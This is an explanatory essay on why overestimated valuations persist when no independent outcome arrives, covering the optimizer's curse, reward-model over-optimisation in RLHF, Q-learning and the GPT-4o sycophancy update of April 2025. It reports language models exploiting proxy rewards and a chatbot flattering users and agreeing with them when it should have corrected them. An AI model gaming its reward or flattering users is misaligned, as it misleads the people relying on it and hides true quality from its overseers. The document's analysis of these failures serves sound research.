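# Errors that never get corrected because no resolution signal arrives

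## How mistaken valuations get corrected, and when they do not

People and machines often value things without knowing exactly what they are worth. A diner rates a restaurant, an investor prices a share, a computer program grades a chatbot's answers. Some of these valuations are too high, and most of the time a later result corrects them, as when the next meal disappoints, the company misses its payments, or the answer fails when someone tries to use it. But in some systems no such result ever arrives, or the result is just the old valuation in a new form, so a score can stay too high for as long as the system runs. Psychologists, decision analysts, economists and machine-learning researchers have all studied parts of this problem, mostly without a common vocabulary.

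Something is overvalued when its score or price is systematically higher than its true value. Random noise makes scores too high at some times and too low at others, so averaging removes it. A resolution signal is information about how something turned out that does not depend on the estimate being checked. It arrives at a resolution event, such as when a bond pays out, a software maintainer reviews a patch, or a teacher compares an answer with the key.

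### The hot stove effect

Feedback tends to correct overvaluation more reliably than undervaluation. The best-known account of this asymmetry comes from organisation theory. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. The book chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) explains it with restaurants, since people return to the places they like and avoid those where they ate badly. A diner who visits a good restaurant on an off night underrates it, does not go back, and so never eats the meal that would change her mind. If she instead overrates a mediocre restaurant after a lucky night, she goes back, and the later meals correct her opinion.

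So learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell and March concluded that learning works against risky and novel options, which are the most likely to turn out badly at first, and that a person or firm can look risk-averse without disliking risk. Slower or sloppier learning weakens the effect because the learner gives more chances to options that started badly, but it also keeps the learner longer with options that really are bad.

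A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 provided unusually clean evidence about underrated options, because it forced many commuters off their normal routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The upside of London Tube strikes*, found that around one in 20 kept their new route after the strike ended. These commuters had been missing a better route, some of them presumably for years. In the longer academic version, *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2017), the effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which fits the idea that the commuters had misjudged their options and had no occasion to test their estimates.

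Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that learners can undervalue an option on average even if a bad first impression only reduces their further sampling rather than ending it. In his example, payoffs have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A learner takes two draws, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. She reads every payoff correctly, but the average of all her draws has an expected value of −0.141, and 58.7% of such learners end up below zero.

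A learner who takes more samples after a good start than after a bad one will underestimate the true value on average, because the extra samples dilute good first impressions more than bad ones. Suppose the true average is 0 and the learner begins with two draws. Ten further draws move a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one further draw moves a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. If the learner instead takes the larger sample after a bad start, the bias turns positive, and in either case it fades as observations accumulate. Learners who update by Bayes' rule allow for the size of their samples, and their beliefs are correct on average. But in Denrell's simulations, 53% to 58% of these learners still finished with beliefs below the true average, depending on how noisy the payoffs were.

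In this literature, overvaluation seems to be the harmless kind of error, which experience corrects. That conclusion assumes that whoever tries an option receives its real payoff.

### Two options, with and without a payoff

Suppose options A and B are both worth 5, but a learner estimates A at 7 and B at 3. She picks A because it looks better and gets a payoff of 5. Counting her initial estimate as one observation, she averages the two and revises her estimate to 6. After nine trials it is (7 + 9 × 5)/10, or 5.2. After n trials it is 5 + 2/(n + 1), which approaches 5 but never falls below it, so she never has a reason to switch to B. Her overestimate of A is nearly corrected, but her estimate of B stays at 3, as the hot stove effect predicts.

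If she instead receives no payoff each time she picks A, only another reading from the estimator that produced the 7, her average stays at 7 however many trials she runs. She keeps choosing A forever at a value 2 points too high, and nothing in her records looks odd.

B's underestimate survives in both versions. With payoffs, it is the only lasting error, and it concerns an option that nobody is using. Without payoffs, the system also continues to overvalue A, the option it keeps choosing.

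Real estimators seldom return the same number twice, but averaging their readings does not remove a consistent error. If the readings of A scatter around the wrong value of 7, averaging them brings the estimate closer to 7 and makes the learner more confident in it. *OSReward* (2026) shows a similar problem in AI models that judge whether another AI system has completed a task on a computer. Running the same judge again on the same input flipped only 6–9% of its verdicts. Using several different judges did not solve the problem either. At least one judge in the pool had the right verdict in 99% of cases, but the judges tended to err together, and a vote could not identify which to trust.

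The payoff supplies what Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, called corrective feedback, meaning data that expose an estimator's error on the options it has led the system to choose. Their subject is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In the simplest setting, known as a bandit, each action yields its reward at once. A program that overrates an action picks it, and the reward it then observes brings the rating down.

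Q-learning, a standard method for tasks with many steps, sets the value of an action to the immediate reward plus the program's own estimate of the best it can do from the next step on. If that estimate is too high, the target is too high, and repeating the action does not correct it. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states in which the program starts at the root and collects its reward at one of the leaves. It passes through the root on every run but reaches any single leaf only occasionally, so errors about the leaves persist and spread up the tree to the values of the states it visits most. In a test problem with known correct values, more visits to a state went with growing error there for long stretches of training, whereas in the bandit they went with shrinking error until learning had converged. Q-learning receives some true rewards, so it falls between the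 two versions of option A, but repetition alone was still not enough to correct its errors.

### The vocabulary of the machine cases

Developers of language models often can't write down a formula for a good output, so they collect human judgements and fit a second model, called a reward model, to them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual method, in which people see two outputs and say which they prefer. The reward model learns to score each output so that the probability of preferring the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward model then replaces people in judging the outputs of the policy, which is the language model being trained. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)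 compares the reward model's role to that of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which supplies the learning signal.

An environment gives real rewards, whereas a reward model gives estimates. A system trained on a reward model therefore optimises a proxy score, which is meant to stand for the true score, or actual quality. When a policy trains for long enough against a reward model that nobody updates, the two scores can diverge.

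A judge is a language model that grades outputs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies reference-free judges, which grade an answer without having the correct one to compare it with. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A self-evaluation loop trains a model on rewards that come from its own verdicts, its confidence, or the agreement between its samples. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a loop in which a single model writes several responses, judges them, and then trains on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This is the second version of option A with an added danger, since the model in training also produces new outputs to suit the readings. In an audit, somebody interrupts the loop by checking a sample of outputs against a source of truth that the grader has no access to.

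### Why the top score tends to be too high

In the example, A's error was there from the start. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows, for decision analysis, that selection can produce such an error even from unbiased estimates. If every option's estimate is right on average and you choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will still exceed the option's true value on average.

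The proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, and its true value is no higher. So the difference between estimate and true value (estimate minus true value) is at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one, and for the best one that difference averages zero.

The size of the error depends on the number of options. In Smith and Winkler's first example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in his *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, all options have the same true value and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate is therefore the one with the highest error. Its expected error is the mean of the largest of n standard normal draws, which equals the integral of x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative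 distribution.

| Equal options | Expected error of the winner (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | about 2.5 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 |

The growth is slow. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard upper bound, the square root of 2 ln n, which is loose for small n (2.1 for ten options) and tightens as n grows. Still, a training run that samples thousands of outputs and keeps the best-scoring ones selects for lucky errors on a larger scale than any committee of decision analysts ever did.

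The curse is worst when the options are equally good. When one option is clearly better, the chooser usually finds it, and luck matters less. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their own figures on this point after a reader found a mistake in the simulation, and the corrected effect was larger. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected error is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original paper. It falls to 0.07 only when the spacing is three standard deviations. Errors that all options share also weaken the effect, because they cannot help one option beat another. But they stay in the winner's score, so a judge that overrates every option inflates that score further.

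Choosing the top score is still reasonable. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that a decision can be the best available even when the estimate of what it will bring is too optimistic. The post's discussion links this overestimate to the older winner's curse, in which the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid is probably the one that most underestimated the costs.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scores better on a small test set. In their main experiment, when the loop reused the same 16 test questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In another experiment, which started from already competent instructions, scores in the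 16-question loops rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before comparing the options. With a prior centred on 5, and true values that vary as much as the errors do, option A's 7 becomes a 6. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Hu and Tang took theirs from a separate pilot study in which they had scored every candidate on unseen questions, so their correction for missing outcomes still relied on earlier outcomes.

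### Three questions to ask of any case

Selection keeps producing overvaluations, which a payoff would normally expose, but this resolution signal may never arrive. Smith and Winkler remark that a decision maker typically never learns the true value of the option she chose. At best she sees one realised outcome, which is partly due to luck. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed record of past actions and does not see even one outcome of its own choices. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) contrasts this with the online setting, where a program that overrates an action tries it, collects data and corrects itself. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the persistent overestimates of offline methods to the same lack of new actions and rewards. Markets can have this problem too, since an ordinary share has no date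 on which its price must meet its fundamental value, meaning what it is worth from the payments it will make, apart from what others will pay for it.

A signal that does arrive may not be independent of the error, as in Hu and Tang's loops. Every test question had a correct answer, so each mark was true, but the loop had already used those questions to choose the winning instruction, so the winner's score partly reflected its luck on them. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the average bias. This took about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget, although a single such check was still off by about 6 points.

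However, new data do not always correct a mistaken valuation. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on past data from randomised treatments and passes a check on separate data. The model predicts that its recommended treatment will do about as well as the best possible one, but the treatment achieves nothing. The error lies in a region that the past data barely cover, and choosing the treatment with the best predicted result leads to that region. New data collected in the same way would miss the error too, because they would also barely cover that region.

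Even when a signal arrives, it may not correct the estimate. It may be too rare. If one reading in ten of option A is a true payoff and nine come from the estimator, and the learner weighs them all equally, her estimate settles at 6.8, which removes a tenth of the error. The learner may also see the outcome but give it little weight. The experiment in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* let some participants see the results of the options they had not picked, which should eliminate the hot stove effect. When the options changed over time, people who saw only their own results chose the better one 44% of the time if the change was an improvement and 67% if it was a deterioration. Full information narrowed the difference to 52% against 64%. Forecasters are a stricter test because they can see every outcome and track their calibration, the agreement between the probabilities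 they state and how often the events happen. If they remain overconfident even then, a true and independent signal is not enough to correct an estimate, and we also need to examine how the learner uses it.

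## A reward model trained once and then optimised against

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers can collect human judgements once, fit a reward model to them, and then train a language model against it for as long as they like. The reward model receives no resolution signal during that training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, which researchers call over-optimisation. The language model's score under the fixed reward model almost always goes up, while its quality by human standards improves for a while and then often gets worse.

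### Where human judgement stops entering

Developers start with a language model already trained to imitate example answers. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developers then fit the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r₁ − r₂) over all the pairs, where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer and r₂ that of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, so the fitting favours scoring preferred answers above rejected ones.

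In the last stage, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. This stage can run for hundreds of thousands of answers without human involvement. All the human input came earlier, when people chose between pairs of answers written by the starting model.

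### The gold-model experiment

Tracking the true score throughout a training run would take a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. They never fed these scores back into training, so they could observe an error that the training process could not correct.

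They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y after optimisation, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the optimised policy writes. It is zero when nothing has changed. A KL divergence of 10 means that these answers have become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely (as a geometric average). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

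Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting model's true score set to zero, the true scores followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α is how quickly the true score improves at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation works against it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start.

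Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher true scores. More labels also helped, but proxies of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Its true score still peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same.

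One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is flawed too. The experiment measures how far small models depart from a larger one, which may not be how far they depart from people.

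### Where the curves peak

The derivative of the best-of-n curve αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to its starting value of zero at d = α/β.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative of αd − βd log d is α − β log d − β, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance. The gain disappears at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

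As an example for best-of-n, suppose α = 1, β = 0.25 and the proxy score equals d. These numbers are illustrative, but Gao and colleagues did find that proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | Proxy score (= d) | True score | Overvaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
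| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 2.50 |

The true score peaks at about 147 answers. Increasing the number to 60,000 raises the proxy score by 58% but loses a third of the gain in true score. The overvaluation is βd², or β times the KL divergence, so it grows steadily throughout. A developer who could see only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at 147.

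With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^1.5, or 4.48, with a true score of 1.79. At twice that distance, the score falls to 1.10. The two methods' distances are not comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same d(α − β log d) curve fits them, with GPT-4's preferences used as the ground truth.

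### Why training does not expose the error

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from the optimizer's curse. If the proxy's errors were only independent noise, and both the noise and the true scores were normally distributed, then on average a fixed share of every proxy gain would be real, equal to V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the true scores and N that of the noise. The true score would then keep rising with the proxy score, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, this kind of noise can't explain why the true score eventually falls.

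They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the labelled ones. In the labelled pairs, for instance, the longer answer might nearly always be the better one, so the reward model would give credit for length. Optimisation would then make answers longer until they exceeded any that a labeller saw. At that point, extra length would no longer help the reader but would still earn a higher score. A person comparing two of these answers would prefer the shorter one, and that label would start to correct the reward model, but the labelling has already finished.

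The KL divergence between the policy and the starting model indicates how poorly the old labels cover the new answers. At a divergence of 10, an answer the policy now writes routinely was typically about 22,000 times rarer under the starting model, so a labelling project that compared a few answers per prompt would almost certainly have missed it.

Even unlimited labels of the same kind would not solve this. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that a reward model generally can't reproduce human preferences exactly. Training can only fit it as closely as possible to preferences about the answers in the data, which come from the starting model. The best fit for those answers is generally not the best fit for a later policy's answers, so the reward model is the wrong fit from the second policy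 update onwards.

An ordinary test on held-out comparisons would miss the problem, since those also come from the starting model. Bai and colleagues (2022) ran a better test, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces. They split a set of comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. This test still misses any errors that the two reward models share, and both learned from the same kind of data.

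A fixed set of labels also limits how much real improvement is possible. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the limit in a simplified model where the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. If an answer appears in none of the M comparisons, the labels give no information about whether it is better than average. The comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so the gain cannot exceed the expected value of the best of those, which is at most about s·√(2 log 2M). This bound has the same slow-growing form as the one for the optimizer's curse. A KL divergence of K sets a second limit of s·√(2K), so once K is well past log M, there is no information left for further optimisation to use.

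Aouad and colleagues then tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score each proxy could deliver rose almost exactly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, although plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only 40%.

### Q-learning, where estimates learn from estimates

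A reward model's errors persist because the labelling stopped. In Q-learning, errors can persist even while the program keeps collecting experience, because it computes the value of one step from its own estimate for the next. Kumar and colleagues tested how serious this is by removing the other possible causes. They gave the program every possible transition in small test problems, along with a neural network large enough to represent the correct values. The error fell quickly at first, then settled well above zero.

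They also proved that, for a family of problems with 2ᴴ states, the number of updates Q-learning needs to reach the right values from its own experience, if it ever does, grows exponentially with H, at least as fast as (1/γ)ᴴ. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the program multiplies later rewards. The neural network makes the problem worse because it uses the same parameters for all states, so an update towards a wrong target at one state can spoil a correct value at another.

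The proposed remedy, DisCor, estimates which targets are still unreliable and gives those transitions less weight. True rewards enter at the end of a task, and this weighting lets their influence spread back one step at a time. On a set of robot tasks, the final success rate was 50% higher than with a standard method. DisCor needs no extra information because the true rewards are already in the data and only have to reach the other estimates. In RLHF with a fixed reward model, no true rewards arrive during optimisation, so reweighting the data could not have the same effect.

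### Remedies that reuse the old labels

The simplest precaution is to stop early. Gao and colleagues found that penalising KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping sooner and did not improve the true score at a given KL distance, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Stopping early limits the damage only if the developer knows when to stop. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found that the turning point varied considerably from run to run. They located it by having an expert model grade about 100 fresh answers every 50 to 100 training steps, a method that needs new grades as well as the old labels.

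Another approach is to fit several reward models to the same comparisons and combine their scores by averaging them or taking the lowest. Such an ensemble helps because its members tend to disagree where the labels do not determine the right score, and taking the lowest score stops the policy from exploiting one member's mistake. But averaging only reduces errors that the members do not share. If each of m members has error variance v and any two members' errors have correlation c, the variance of the average is v(c + (1 − c)/m). With a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the variance by 40%, and even an unlimited number would only halve it.

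Experiments support this. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and did best when their members differed from pretraining onward rather than only in fine-tuning. Even then, some kinds of over-optimisation persisted because every member made similar errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the same explanation in terms of information, saying that an ensemble adds no information about answers outside the training data.

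Ackermann and colleagues tried to get more use out of the old labels. After some training, they refit the reward model to the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The ideal weight is the probability of the two answers under the current policy divided by their probability under the starting model. With unlimited data, this weighting would produce the best compromise for the current policy. With limited data it is fragile, because the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and the weights become enormous as the policy moves away from the starting model.

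In practice they raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. The results were still good. On a summarisation task, according to a gold model, a small model beat the reference summaries 63% of the time with standard training and 74% of the time with their method. On a chatbot task the same model improved only from 21% to about 25%.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the reweighting, because the method also resets the KL penalty at each stage, so that the penalty measures distance from the latest policy rather than from the starting model. In a separate comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, resetting the penalty alone won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without any change to the reward model, although each version was run only once.

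*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's newest answers, but without new human labels. This exposes the reward model to unfamiliar answers, but the signal about their quality still comes from the system's own scores, so nothing corrects an error that those scores share.

### New labels in rounds

The remaining option is iterated RLHF, in which developers train a policy, have labellers compare its new answers, fit a new reward model and train again. Each round provides labels for the kind of answer the policy learned to write in the previous round, which is the corrective feedback that a single round lacks.

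Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. Split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k each, and assume that α and β stay the same and that distances add up. The total true score is then

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the new labels add βd log k. One can take this a step further and work out the new peak, which turns out to be k times as far away and k times as high. In the example with a peak of 1.79, four rounds would raise it to 7.17. This is because the assumptions make every round as productive as the first. Gao and colleagues warned that the formula could hold only up to some number of rounds.

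Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The gap between proxy and true scores shrank from round to round. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive at similar divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

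The best results came from fitting each new reward model to all the labels collected so far, but this alone doesn't show that fresh labels matter, since a larger set of old ones would also have helped. Stronger evidence comes from the reward models that Wolf and colleagues fitted only to the latest round's labels. These had no more data than the first reward model, and they still prevented the collapse. They seem to have worked because their labels came from a more recent policy.

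New labels correct the reward model more easily than they repair the policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. Restarting from the original model each time was more reliable but discarded any gains from earlier rounds.

Labels can also be collected much more frequently as the policy changes. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their best method matched what 200,000 achieved when all the labelled responses came from the starting model. The labels came from a simulator based on a larger reward model.

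Two other changes contributed to that tenfold saving. First, the method generated sixteen answers to each prompt and requested a label for the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most. An ensemble used this way does bring in new information, because it determines which pair is labelled next. The evidence that such selection helps is mixed. Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing which answers the expert should assess, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an earlier study by Gleave and Irving that found choosing by ensemble disagreement no better than choosing at random. The second change was to add a small constant to every training signal. Without it, performance collapsed partway through training despite the steady supply of new labels.

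The content of each judgement matters as well. Ye and Benton trained one model to write short stories and another to plan AI safety experiments, with a stronger model as the expert. They compared each method with the improvement from having the expert grade every answer. Training against a fixed weak grader achieved 8% of that improvement for the stories and 39% for the plans, even when they stopped at the best moment. When they regularly retrained the grader on the expert's written assessments of new answers, training achieved all of the improvement in both tasks, with a third as many expert judgements for the stories and a tenth as many for the plans.

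They then repeated the story experiment with the same number of judgements but kept only the expert's numerical scores. Each update made the grader agree with the expert again, but the policy over-optimised again within 200 steps. Scores show which story is better but not why, so they probably make it easier for the grader to learn a wrong rule that happens to fit them.

In nearly all of these experiments, a larger model stands in for the human labellers, and its scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues note that real labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks like what they wanted, a further problem that this set-up leaves out. New labels from the same people would repeat that error in every round.

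## User approval as the reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the experiments with a fixed reward model, people stopped judging answers before the policy's training began. OpenAI's ChatGPT, by contrast, had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and they could rate its answers with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. That April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on those ratings. The new version flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them, a behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

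### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its updates on several reward signals, which cover such things as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

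OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the ratings a larger role. The article, for which the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

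Before the launch, the offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries a new version while the rest keep the old one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the A/B tests counted ratings, preferences and usage, so they measured much the same thing that the new reward had encouraged. If users liked flattery, a more flattering model would score better on both the A/B tests and the reward.

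OpenAI also had experienced model designers chat with each candidate and compare its behaviour with the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should act. Some said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, so the warning may have been more specific than the official account suggests. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had reacted well, and later called the release the wrong decision.

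The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

### Why more ratings would not have helped

A thumbs-up records whether an answer pleased the person reading it. People usually give it before they can know whether the advice was good. A business plan, for example, may take a year to fail. So the rating partly reflects the answer's quality, but it is also noisy and tends to be higher when the answer is agreeable.

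Suppose an honest answer is truly 0.2 points better than a flattering one, but flattery adds 0.5 points to a rating, and the ratings of each answer have a standard deviation of one point. The flattering answer leads by 0.3 points on average. If each answer gets a single rating, the flattering one is rated higher 58% of the time. With 100 ratings each, it has the higher average 98% of the time, and with 1,000 it practically always does.

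People seem to rate sycophantic answers more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

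Nobody could say who was at fault in those conflicts. In a companion experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues used written scenarios in which an online community had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Readers again rated sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality, while those answers moved them two points further from the community's verdict. Both experiments measured intentions rather than later behavior.

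These results also bear on one of the remedies OpenAI announced in April, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A later rating can reflect consequences the user has noticed since the conversation. But if a chatbot persuades a user that a quarrel was the other person's fault, the user may remain satisfied with that advice for months.

How much raters favor agreeable answers depends on who the raters are and what they are rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took three public collections of human preferences and calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

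| Collection | All cases | User makes a valid factual claim | User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (votes by visitors to a public site) | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since a model should agree with a user who is right. The last column matters more, and the three groups of raters differ widely in it. ChatGPT's ratings probably resemble Chatbot Arena's most, because both come from people judging answers to their own questions. The collections also contain different questions and answers, so the raters may not account for the whole difference.

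Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented model families after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned to imitate example answers. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one family, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. That reward gives no information about whether the model should share a user's politics.

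The models in that study were small, and other companies' models had written many of their example answers. Some of the sycophancy may have come from the preference training those other models had been through. The study also doesn't establish what happened to GPT-4o, whose update added a reward from live users to a model already in service.

### The complaints that ended it

The correction came from people who judged the chatbot by something other than whether its answers pleased them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users complained right away about unearned flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential." This user already knew the idea was bad, so the question tested the chatbot in a way that a sincere question from a hopeful café owner could not have.

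The public reaction was the resolution event. Many of the complaints presumably came from the same kinds of people who had supplied the ratings, but they were about how a chatbot should behave, and they reached OpenAI through public posts that were not part of the reward. OpenAI mentions only early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, so the complaints may not have been the only trigger.

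Before the launch, OpenAI had a fairly independent signal in the expert testers' doubts, but it gave them less weight than the A/B results. This was an error of judgement, which also occurs among forecasters who stay overconfident after seeing their outcomes.

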